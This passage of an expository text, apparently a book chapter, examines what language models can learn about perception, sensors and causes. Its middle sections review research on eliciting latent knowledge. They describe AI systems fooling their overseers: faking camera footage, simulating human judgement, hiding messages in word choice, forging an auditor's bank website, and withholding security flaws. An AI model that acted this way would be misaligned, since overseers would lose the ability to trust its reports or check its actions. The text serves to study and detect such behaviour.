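The gain became positive as training went on, and counts of which words occur together could not fully explain it. The researchers traced the effect to the middle layers of the network, where certain components carry information from the object in the scene to the place where the model predicts the word. The "scene" in this version was still text, but the same pattern appeared when they replaced the notes with data from photographs, processed by a vision model trained without captions. Ordinary next-word prediction can apparently link words to things, provided the data contains something other than words.

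### Colour, pitch and taste

Researchers can measure how much text contains about what people perceive, a question none of these arguments settles. Colour is a convenient place to start because scientists have mapped it. In the CIELAB colour space, every colour has a position in three dimensions, and the distance between two positions corresponds to how different the colours look.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English had named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they calculated the average position of the samples given that name. They then took three text-trained models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and extracted the *vector* for each name, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. To keep the context neutral,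 they put the names into sentences that differed only in the colour name, such as "the skirt is red" and "the skirt is blue".

They asked whether names that lie close together on the map also lie close together in the model. In these sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement). This modest correlation was statistically significant even with only 18 names, and it disappeared when the colours were shuffled. A simple linear formula could also predict a sample's position on the map from the vectors for its names. The share of the variation it explained was about 0.75 higher than with shuffled colours. Plain counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well on that test, at 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the structure can be recovered from which words appear near each other.

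The models placed warm colours more accurately than cool ones, which fits earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. The experiment also illustrates Harnad's worry, because the text supplied a rough arrangement of the colour words, but the researchers needed samples that people had already looked at and named to connect that arrangement to actual colours.

Two years later, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli would seem to a person (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2023). The models received only symbols, such as computer codes for colours. The correlations with human judgements reached 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour, but only 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. For pitch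 and consonants, the researchers could also measure how well one half of their human participants agreed with the other half. Those correlations were 0.90 and 0.46, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The models also reproduced Western listeners' tendency to hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than two notes slightly closer together. When GPT-4 named colours in Russian, it divided blue into a lighter and a darker colour, as Russian speakers do.

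Some of this is less surprising than it looks. Many books on music explain octaves, and a model can recognise one from the frequencies alone, because the higher frequency is double the lower. Each prompt also included three real human ratings as examples, and four of the six datasets came from published research that the models might have seen in training, though the pitch and consonant data were too new. Marjieh and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, so it does not matter whether the model remembered a textbook or worked the answer out.

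### Where agreement with people falls off

Colours and pitches have a tidy structure that scientists have written about at length. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 English words from two large collections of human ratings, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

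The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human participants had received, and ran each model four times. They had to change one phrase because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would reply that they had no body when asked how much they experienced something by smelling or touching. The researchers instead asked how much human beings experience it that way.

The models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5 on most of the Glasgow qualities, and GPT-4's correlation for pleasantness was 0.93. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and for movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues then tested whether a single run of a model resembled a single person less than two people resemble each other. The table gives the number of qualities on which they found no evidence that it did.

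| Model | Training included images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A further analysis compared whole patterns of ratings to see whether words that resemble each other for people also do so for a model. Pasta should be closer to noodles than to roses, for instance, even though all three have a smell. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor qualities, and another 0.2 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor qualities, and about equally low for movement. The steady decline from non-sensorimotor qualities through the senses to movement therefore appears only in OpenAI's models, while the gap between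 non-sensorimotor qualities and everything else appears in both families. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. To see whether the images helped, the researchers used the human ratings to work out how closely each of the 18 qualities is tied to vision. The tie is close for how easily people can imagine a thing and very weak for taste. The more closely a quality is tied to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. The strength of this tie accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's models and 26% between Google's.

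One would expect that pattern if pictures had helped. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than pictures, and the companies have published few details of how they trained either model, as Xu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Other evidence suggests that pictures did not help. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on the earlier models by 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste, although pictures should have helped most with colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4 on their tests. A clean test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

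A model's ratings can differ from people's even when the model has the relevant information. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, whose pattern of sensory and movement ratings matched people's at only 0.19. Its ratings for vision correlated with human ones at −0.08, even though it accepts images as input. Training it on human ratings of English words raised the match to 0.72 on a separate set of test words. Training it only on Dutch sensory ratings raised the match in English to 0.58 and also improved its movement ratings, which the Dutch data did not cover.

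A few thousand ratings cannot have taught the model what hundreds of other things feel like, so much of the information must already have been in the model. But when the researchers presented similar information as questions and answers, training on it hardly improved the model's ratings, so part of what the model learned from the training ratings was probably how people use a rating scale.

### Rating a word and saying what comes to mind

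Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models mostly from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice and adventure. People understand these concepts partly through experience. "Art", for example, may bring to mind a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

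In one experiment, the researchers gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into those about the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and purely verbal associations. They checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people had. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 words and different categories, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

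The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Another language model sorted the answers, which could have distorted the results, but the correlation changed by only about 0.01 when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand.

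The gap was far smaller when the researchers asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. The models can use much of this information when someone names the dimension but seldom produce it otherwise, so it is unelicited in the sense used earlier.

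The listing task may measure what is most prominent to people rather than what they know, because they list whatever comes to mind. Developers train chatbots to give helpful answers, and a definition or a synonym may seem more helpful than a memory of a concert. The human answers to the 293 nouns also came from German speakers, while the models worked from English translations, but that cannot explain the whole gap if the second experiment found one of similar size. The result still matters for the pain-relief assistant, which might agree closely with patients when asked to rate how strongly "surgery" relates to fear, yet not mention fear at all when asked to plan a patient's care after surgery.

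The wording of a prompt can bring out some of what a language model doesn't show unprompted. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text, to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. The models wrote a continuation, and the researchers averaged the models' internal states over it. For each caption, they listed the other captions closest to it in the language model, and the pictures closest to its matching picture in a vision model trained only on images. They then matched captions to their pictures and scored the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common.

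Telling the language model to see raised its agreement with the vision model and lowered its agreement with a similar model for sounds. Telling it to hear did the reverse. One caption was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other dishes.

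The effect appeared only when the model wrote something, not when it merely processed the caption. Removing the sensory words from what it wrote reduced the agreement, but so did adding random visual words to the captions, so the details had to fit the scene. In a practical test, a model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. Asking it to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

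Wang and colleagues describe these as perceptually grounded representations, which overstates what they show. The model had learned from text what this dish usually looks like, and the prompt got it to use that information. If the cook had burnt the omelette in this photograph and the caption didn't mention it, telling the model to see could not have revealed the burn.

### What nobody wrote down

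Xie and Alanwar compare language to a community's shared codebook, in which each word is an index and the content it points to is in the listener's head. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn which things are similar and how they combine, but it has to infer the content from neighbouring entries. People born blind do something similar when they learn from language what animals look like. Their knowledge mostly matches that of sighted people, though least closely for colour. But they can connect many other words to what they touch, hear and do, which a model trained only on text cannot do for any word.

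Some of the content never gets into text. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, in all 17 languages measured, while the senses take in roughly a billion. Most of that input is of no interest to anyone, but it includes important things that people seldom describe. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that their models did worst on movement partly because people write less about how they move than about what they see. A nursing textbook can list the steps for turning a patient with a broken hip, but it is unlikely to describe how an experienced nurse shifts her grip when she feels him tense.

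People also use the same word for different things without noticing. Xie and Alanwar report a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts behind a common noun such as "penguin". Each person assumed that the others shared their concept. The problem is probably worse for pain, because two people can look at the same penguin but can't feel each other's pain. If one patient writes "burning" for a mild sting and another writes it for something unbearable, the word alone does not show the difference. A model might infer it, but only if the patients also wrote something that indicates it, such as that one of them couldn't sleep.

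Other facts are missing from text because nobody checked. For example, the night staff may never have asked a patient about her pain. Training on more medical journals may improve a model's estimate for patients like her without revealing whether she was awake at three in the morning.

Text also cannot contain a record of what has not happened yet. When the past determines an outcome, people can still predict it from existing records, as astronomers do when they calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead. Existing records are not enough to determine how a particular patient will respond to a drug she has never taken. Studies of other patients might show that the drug helps six in ten, and a good model could learn that figure and adjust it for her age and kidney function. But nobody can record whether the drug helps her until she has taken it.

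## What sensors record and what they miss

A heart monitor records a patient's pulse through the night, even when nobody is taking notes. At one reading per second, it produces 28,800 readings in eight hours. As with text, nobody has to label them, because a model can learn by predicting each reading from the ones before it. To predict them well, it has to learn patterns such as how far a pulse drops in sleep and how quickly it settles after exertion. Cameras and microphones record far more data per second, which can also include people talking about what is in front of the camera.

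### One child's video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network turned each frame and each transcribed utterance into a vector. Training used no labels for what the frames showed; it moved the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they had not.

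The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "car", and four frames, one of which showed a car. Across 22 concepts, it chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A copy trained on the same frames and utterances, but with the pairings shuffled at random, scored 26.7%, so the network's ability came from what the child had seen and heard together. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned web images, scored 66.7% on the same test.

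The network did much worse on pictures of objects against a white background, which looked nothing like the child's home. It scored 34.7% across 64 kinds of object, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The network also learned much less from ordinary speech than from deliberate labels. The researchers estimate that one labelled frame was as useful as at least seven frames paired with whatever people happened to be saying.

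The experiment showed that a fairly general learning method could link words to things from a small part of one child's experience. In the 2026 experiments described above, Wu, Ma and colleagues examined how such links form inside a model.

The child's-view network did badly on the word "hand". People in the recordings mostly said it while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. More video of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake. Correcting it required recordings of people talking about hands when there was no sand.

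### When two states give the same reading

Different footage could correct the mistake about "hand", but no amount of footage will fill gaps that come from the sensor itself. A sensor turns a state of the world, *x*, into a reading, *g(x)*. If *g(x₁) = g(x₂)*, a system that receives only the reading cannot distinguish *x₁* from *x₂*. Computer scientists call this *partial observability*.

Real sensors are noisy, so one state can produce several readings. What matters then is whether both states produce them with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why:

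odds of pain after a reading = odds before × P(reading | pain) / P(reading | fever)

Suppose 50 patients are in pain without a fever and 50 have a fever without pain. If both conditions produce a pulse of 110 equally often, each such reading multiplies the odds that a patient is in pain by 1, so they stay even after a million readings. If pain were just 1.01 times as likely as fever to produce that reading, a thousand independent readings of 110 from one patient would move the odds to about 21,000 to one in favor of pain. More independent readings can therefore make up for a weak sensor, but not for one that responds the same way to both conditions.

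Suppose we also use a thermometer, which reads high for 45 of the 50 patients with a fever and 5 of the 50 in pain. Of the 50 patients with a normal reading, 45 are in pain, so a normal reading raises the probability of pain from 50% to 90%. On average, the thermometer supplies about 0.53 bits of information, as much as the patient's own answer in the earlier example. A second heart monitor would add none, because pain and fever would raise its reading just as they raise the first monitor's. A camera pointed at the patient's face would have a related problem, because people grimace for many reasons.

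A second monitor protects against faults that the two monitors don't share. If a loose clip makes each monitor wrong one time in ten, and the clips come loose independently, both will be wrong together one time in a hundred. But if an equally frequent fault is in a recorder that both monitors share, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and their agreement will make the error more convincing.

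A record over time can also distinguish states that a single reading cannot. A pulse of 110 should fall within minutes if it came from a walk to the bathroom, but may not if it came from pain. Two histories are then indistinguishable only if they produce the same record over the whole period.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable *observable* for someone who receives it directly and *latent* for everyone else. People can often work out a latent variable from its effects. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle used a telescope to find the planet about one degree from the calculated position. The inference worked because the readings for Uranus would have been different if Neptune had been somewhere else.

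People may also receive a reading that distinguishes two states but be unable to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to its operator. The scans contain information about the shapes and distances of objects, which the drone's software can extract from the points but the operator cannot.

A sensor can also stop distinguishing between states. In another of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements, and the station's wind gauge jams, so it reads "no wind" at every wind speed. The AI's best option is then to estimate the wind from how windy the place usually is and from the temperature and rainfall. This earns the most reward if the developers mark its answers against a second station, but if they mark them against the jammed gauge, answering "no wind" gets full marks every time.

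### The guarded diamond

The calculations above assume that nobody is choosing actions based on the readings they would produce. That assumption fails for a system that searches for actions with good readings. If one plan in 10,000 would fool a pair of sensors, a plan picked at random almost certainly won't, but a search through a million plans will find about 100 that do.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this danger with a thought experiment. An AI controls a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a camera's video so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they will judge safe. Many of these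 sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep robbers out, while another might let a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

The camera gives the same reading whether the diamond is there or somebody has tampered with the camera, but the predictor also receives the actions as input. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor outputs an image of a diamond *because* somebody will tamper with the camera, its internal state must reflect the tampering somehow. If they are right, the system contains the information, but nobody has elicited it.

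To get at the predictor's information, developers could train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. The developers want a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's information into human terms. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

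| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The robber takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters give the right answer and get the same score, so training could produce either one. Adding cases like the last row would make things worse if the people labeling them could see only the camera footage, because they would answer "yes" and the human simulator would score higher.

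More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on sensors alone, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all, and because they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard a diamond against its own security system. Even sending someone to look might not be enough, since the system could stop the visitor and forge the visitor's report.

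A participant in a published dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, describes the extreme version of this worry, in which a capable system trained to look good would seize the sensors and control everything that might affect them. The same participant doubts this would happen, because training also rewards many actions that really are good, and some of that should shape what the system does. The diamond argument needs only a plan that looks good on camera and a reporter that relies on the camera, so it doesn't depend on the extreme version.

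### Proposed remedies and their objections

Christiano and colleagues counted a remedy as a failure if anyone could describe a coherent case, however unusual, in which it would not work.

Some remedies improve the labels. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and she exploits one while the observers check three others and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers would answer wrongly and lose marks. But a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws would get full marks and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

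AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues reply that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they could not use it to answer the question.

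Other remedies keep the same labels and penalise some feature that a human simulator should have. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, so a penalty on size might favour the direct translator. But the human model stays the same size as AI advances, while the translator may keep growing as predictors become more complicated. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues consider it weaker because they could not rule out a set of questions on which translating would be quicker than simulating a human.

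Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the last things the predictor computes, since the predicted video comes at the end of the computation and the theft should come earlier. This could fail if a robber hacks the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal, because what people will believe is then determined before what happens to the diamond. Another check compares the reporter's answers about two nearly identical events, only one of which shows visible signs of tampering. A bad reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

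The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that the organisation invited from outside in 2022. It received 197 and awarded $274,000. An honest reporter gives different answers in two worlds that look the same on camera, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters for varying their answers. A dishonest reporter can get that reward by varying its answers at random. Another group rewarded answers that helped a second AI with some task, but a reporter could hide helpful messages in its choice of words.

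Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter if its answers change suddenly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. If a series of robbers each put a screen in front of the camera, the first in one second and each of the others in half the time of the one before, the movement eventually fits between two frames. An honest reporter's answers hardly change from one robbery to the next, while a human simulator's answer flips as soon as the camera misses the movement. However, a predictor might store information about the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would change the predictor's state only slightly but reverse the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change suddenly too.

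The counterexamples show that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail on real systems, because under the rule, a case counts however unlikely it is. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method solves the problem even in the worst case.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved a more general result about training that gives feedback only on a system's behaviour. It concerns systems that are *robustly capable*, meaning that they choose the best action according to the training objective under any change in their environment. If the training does not favour some of these systems over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Such training therefore cannot guarantee an honest system.

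The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't cover training that favors some robustly capable systems over others, for example because of how they work internally. The penalties above are attempts at such training, as are methods that check a model's internals for signs of tampering.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Measurement tampering* happens when a system makes several measurements show a good result without achieving it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a model's internal state can reveal tampering. In one dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a list represents a vault and one item represents a diamond. Other lines of code represent a robber and a protector, who alter the vault's contents. The program then measures the greatest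 shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the printed contents include "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three tests if it leaves a rock of the same hardness and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents.

Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and may forge a bank's website to deceive the auditor. A third contains functions that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The last is an artificial task about editing text.

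Each dataset has a trusted part, simple enough that the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, which includes some fake successes, where every measurement is positive but wrong. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs for training and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fake successes. The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn each model into a detector of fakes without giving it the true answers. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

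One method used examples of failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state, to recognise such disagreements, hoping it would also respond when tampering succeeded. The method requires several measurements that are hard to fool all at once.

This probe performed best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. Some other methods ranked fake successes above real ones on the stories more often than not. The probe also clearly beat the simple baselines on the text-editing task. Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a model trained on the true answers. The simple baselines beat the new methods on the computer functions.

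These results are consistent with the limit on sensors. A real success and a fake one produce the same measurements, and a probe could separate them only because the model also received the program, which differs between them. The results also provide little evidence about a system that actively looks for undetectable tampering, because the researchers constructed the fakes themselves.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a related approach to telling whether a diamond is still in the vault or only appears to be. This kind of detector learns what a model's internal state normally looks like and flags departures, so nobody has to know in advance what kind of tampering to expect.

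Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to recognise when a model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

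On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one detector averaged 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Outside arithmetic, the detectors' average scores for Llama were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. Detectors had mostly done as well or better on an earlier version of the data with only two names, probably because they could detect the name instead of the faulty reasoning, the same kind of error as linking "hand" to sand.

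Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that existing test models fall short in several ways. They trained models to find security flaws in computer code and withhold them. They think a useful test model should withhold an answer only when it judges that its overseer doesn't have it, resist attempts to extract the answer, and keep its ability to find the flaws. If training destroyed that ability, the answer might no longer be there to recover, and a failed attempt to elicit it would not show whether the method works.

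### Choices made before the first reading

All these methods start from measurements that somebody designed, and the design can make different states produce the same reading before the data reach any model. A heart monitor that stores five-minute averages records 76 beats per minute both for a patient whose pulse was steady at 76 and for one whose pulse was 70 except for half a minute at 130, when she may have had a stab of pain.

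Högberg and colleagues describe a project to catalogue fresh craters on Mars. The researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because nobody had photographed the spot beforehand. A model trained on these labels would partly learn where the spacecraft had taken pictures.

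In another project they describe, researchers trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. The images contained no more information than before, but confusing two types of terrain was no longer an error if both belonged to the same class. Each label also conveyed less information, at most 2.3 bits with 5 classes, compared with 3.8 with 14. Högberg and colleagues point out that, to choose between the two sets, people planning a rover landing would have to decide which types of terrain they need to tell apart and how many errors they can accept.

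The Mars researchers at least knew which classes they had merged. Högberg and colleagues also report a study of public MRI scans that had undergone undocumented processing. This made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans. Testing the model on more of the public scans would not have revealed the problem, because the same processing had made those easier too.

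## What acting in the world adds to watching it

A camera above a hospital bed can record that patients are usually comfortable when their reading lamps are off. That doesn't show whether switching off a lamp would make a patient more comfortable, and more video may never show it. A nurse could find out by switching off a lamp and checking how the patient responds.

### Two stories that fit the same records

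Suppose a ward has 100 beds, each with its own lamp, and a system records at ten o'clock every night which lamps are off and which patients are comfortable. A typical night looks like this:

| | Comfortable | In pain |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 40 | 10 |
| Lamp on | 10 | 40 |

Darkness may relieve pain. Suppose patients switch off half the lamps for reasons unrelated to their pain, and 80% of those in the dark become comfortable, compared with 20% of those in the light. Alternatively, pain may keep people awake and reading. Suppose half the patients are comfortable whether their lamps are on or off, and 80% of them switch off their lamps to sleep, compared with 20% of the patients in pain.

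Both stories predict exactly the same table, so, as with the pulse of 110, more records of the same kind would not favour either.

Now a nurse turns off all 100 lamps early in the evening at a master switch. If darkness relieves pain, about 80 patients should be comfortable at ten. If pain keeps the lamps on, about 50 should be comfortable, because the switch does nothing to the pain. Chance would typically move either figure by only four or five, so the result would distinguish the two explanations, provided nothing else about the evening was unusual. To guard against that, the nurse could toss a coin for each bed to decide whether its lamp goes off, then compare dark beds with lit ones on the same night.

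Statisticians write the proportion in the records as P(comfortable | lamp off), which is 0.8 in both stories. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(comfortable | *do*(lamp off)) for the proportion when somebody switches the lamp off regardless of what usually determines its setting. This is 0.8 if darkness relieves pain and 0.5 if pain keeps the lamps on. A system can predict the records without knowing this second proportion, but an assistant needs it to recommend switching off lamps.

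A result near 50 could also arise because the nurse who brings the evening painkillers switches off the lamp as she leaves. To test that, somebody would have to relieve some patients' pain without touching their lamps and see whether the lamps went off.

### When watching is enough

Anyone who sees the result of the nurse's action can use it, including a system that only reads the log. If a power cut put out half the lamps one evening in March, the old records may already contain the answer. Medical journals report many trials in which researchers assigned treatments at random, and a language model that reads those reports gets evidence about causes without treating anybody.

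Records of actions may not show what the actions caused if the reasons for them also affected the outcome. Hospital records describe many treatments, but doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, which also affects recovery. This misled the pneumonia program about asthma. If the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, an analyst can compare patients who were alike in those respects but received different treatments, though it is hard to be sure that nothing is missing. When treatments are assigned by coin toss, the analyst doesn't need a complete record of these influences, because the toss does not depend on the patient.

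Timing can also rule out some explanations. If the lamps usually go off an hour before the pain eases, the relief cannot have caused the darkness. But the painkiller explanation also fits that order, since a tablet takes time to work.

### The kittens in the carousel

The ward example concerns learning about causes, but an animal might need control over its movement for something more basic, learning to use its eyes. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this on kittens reared in the dark. The kittens spent three hours a day in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other along, so both received equivalent visual stimulation but only the walker controlled it.

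Held and Hein then put the kittens on a *visual cliff*, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The walkers told the two sides apart, while the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop this skill.

Held's group later had kittens see through one eye while walking and through the other while riding. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. If the rides had simply discouraged them from responding to what they saw, they would have failed with both eyes. In related experiments, people wore prisms that shifted their view sideways. They learned to correct for the shift by walking around, but not by riding in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they drove it themselves. Control alone was therefore not enough, and Held's group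 concluded that people had to practise the same kind of movement that they needed to correct.

Other researchers had difficulty repeating these results, especially those of the kitten experiment, and some found that people could adapt to prisms without moving. A later team suspected that the passenger kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. The team let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars racing around a track, and others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to distinguish the shallow side from the deep one, but kittens that received similar light and had nothing to hold their attention did not.

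Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes. Although that result seems to show that walking is unnecessary, the kittens could have learned how the view changed with those other movements. The passengers in the original experiment may also have seen as well as the walkers did, and lacked only a connection between what they saw and how to move their legs.

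A more recent experiment placed pairs of mice on large trackballs in virtual reality. One mouse's steps controlled its display, while the other's ball and display moved the same way whatever it did. Normal visual processing failed to develop in the second mouse's brain. Its steps also had no regular relation to what it saw, so either that irregularity or the lack of control could have been the cause. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that mice raised without normal coupling between movement and vision lack the usual brain response to a mismatch between the two until they first experience that coupling.

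Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of controlling the movement, using 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each pair held two devices that were fixed to the same bar and vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects. One person moved the bar, and the other let their hand move with it. Both then judged which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide, was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that being in control helped. But the active partner had been told to sweep the bar at a constant speed, which left little to control, and several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space.

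These experiments support the idea that movement helps by producing regular, informative experience and by holding attention. Whether a learner must control the movement is still unsettled. Developers can also give a machine an exact record of the movements that produced each view, which nobody could give the passenger kitten.

### Learning from video and 62 hours of robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) combined such records with a much larger amount of ordinary video in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network of up to a billion adjustable numbers on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid patches of each clip, and the network predicted a numerical summary of the missing parts instead of their exact pixels. It could therefore learn how objects move without predicting the position of every leaf on a tree.

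The network learned a good deal by watching. In one test, it received video of somebody cooking that stopped one second before the next action. With a small classifier added, its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. But it couldn't predict what would happen if a robot moved its hand to the left, because its training didn't include actions as inputs.

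For that, the researchers used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of a robot arm that people operated remotely. Each frame came with seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. An *action* was the change in those numbers over a quarter of a second. The researchers froze the first network and trained a second to predict the summary of the next frame from the earlier frames and the action. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded.

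These recordings contain other people's interventions. The operators chose their movements by looking at the scene, which the camera usually recorded too, so their reasons probably distort the data less than doctors' reasons distort hospital records.

To act, the robot needs a picture of the goal. The planning program generates 800 candidate actions and uses the model to predict the result of each. Over ten rounds of refinement, it searches for the action that minimises

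distance = | predicted summary after the action − summary of the goal picture |

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

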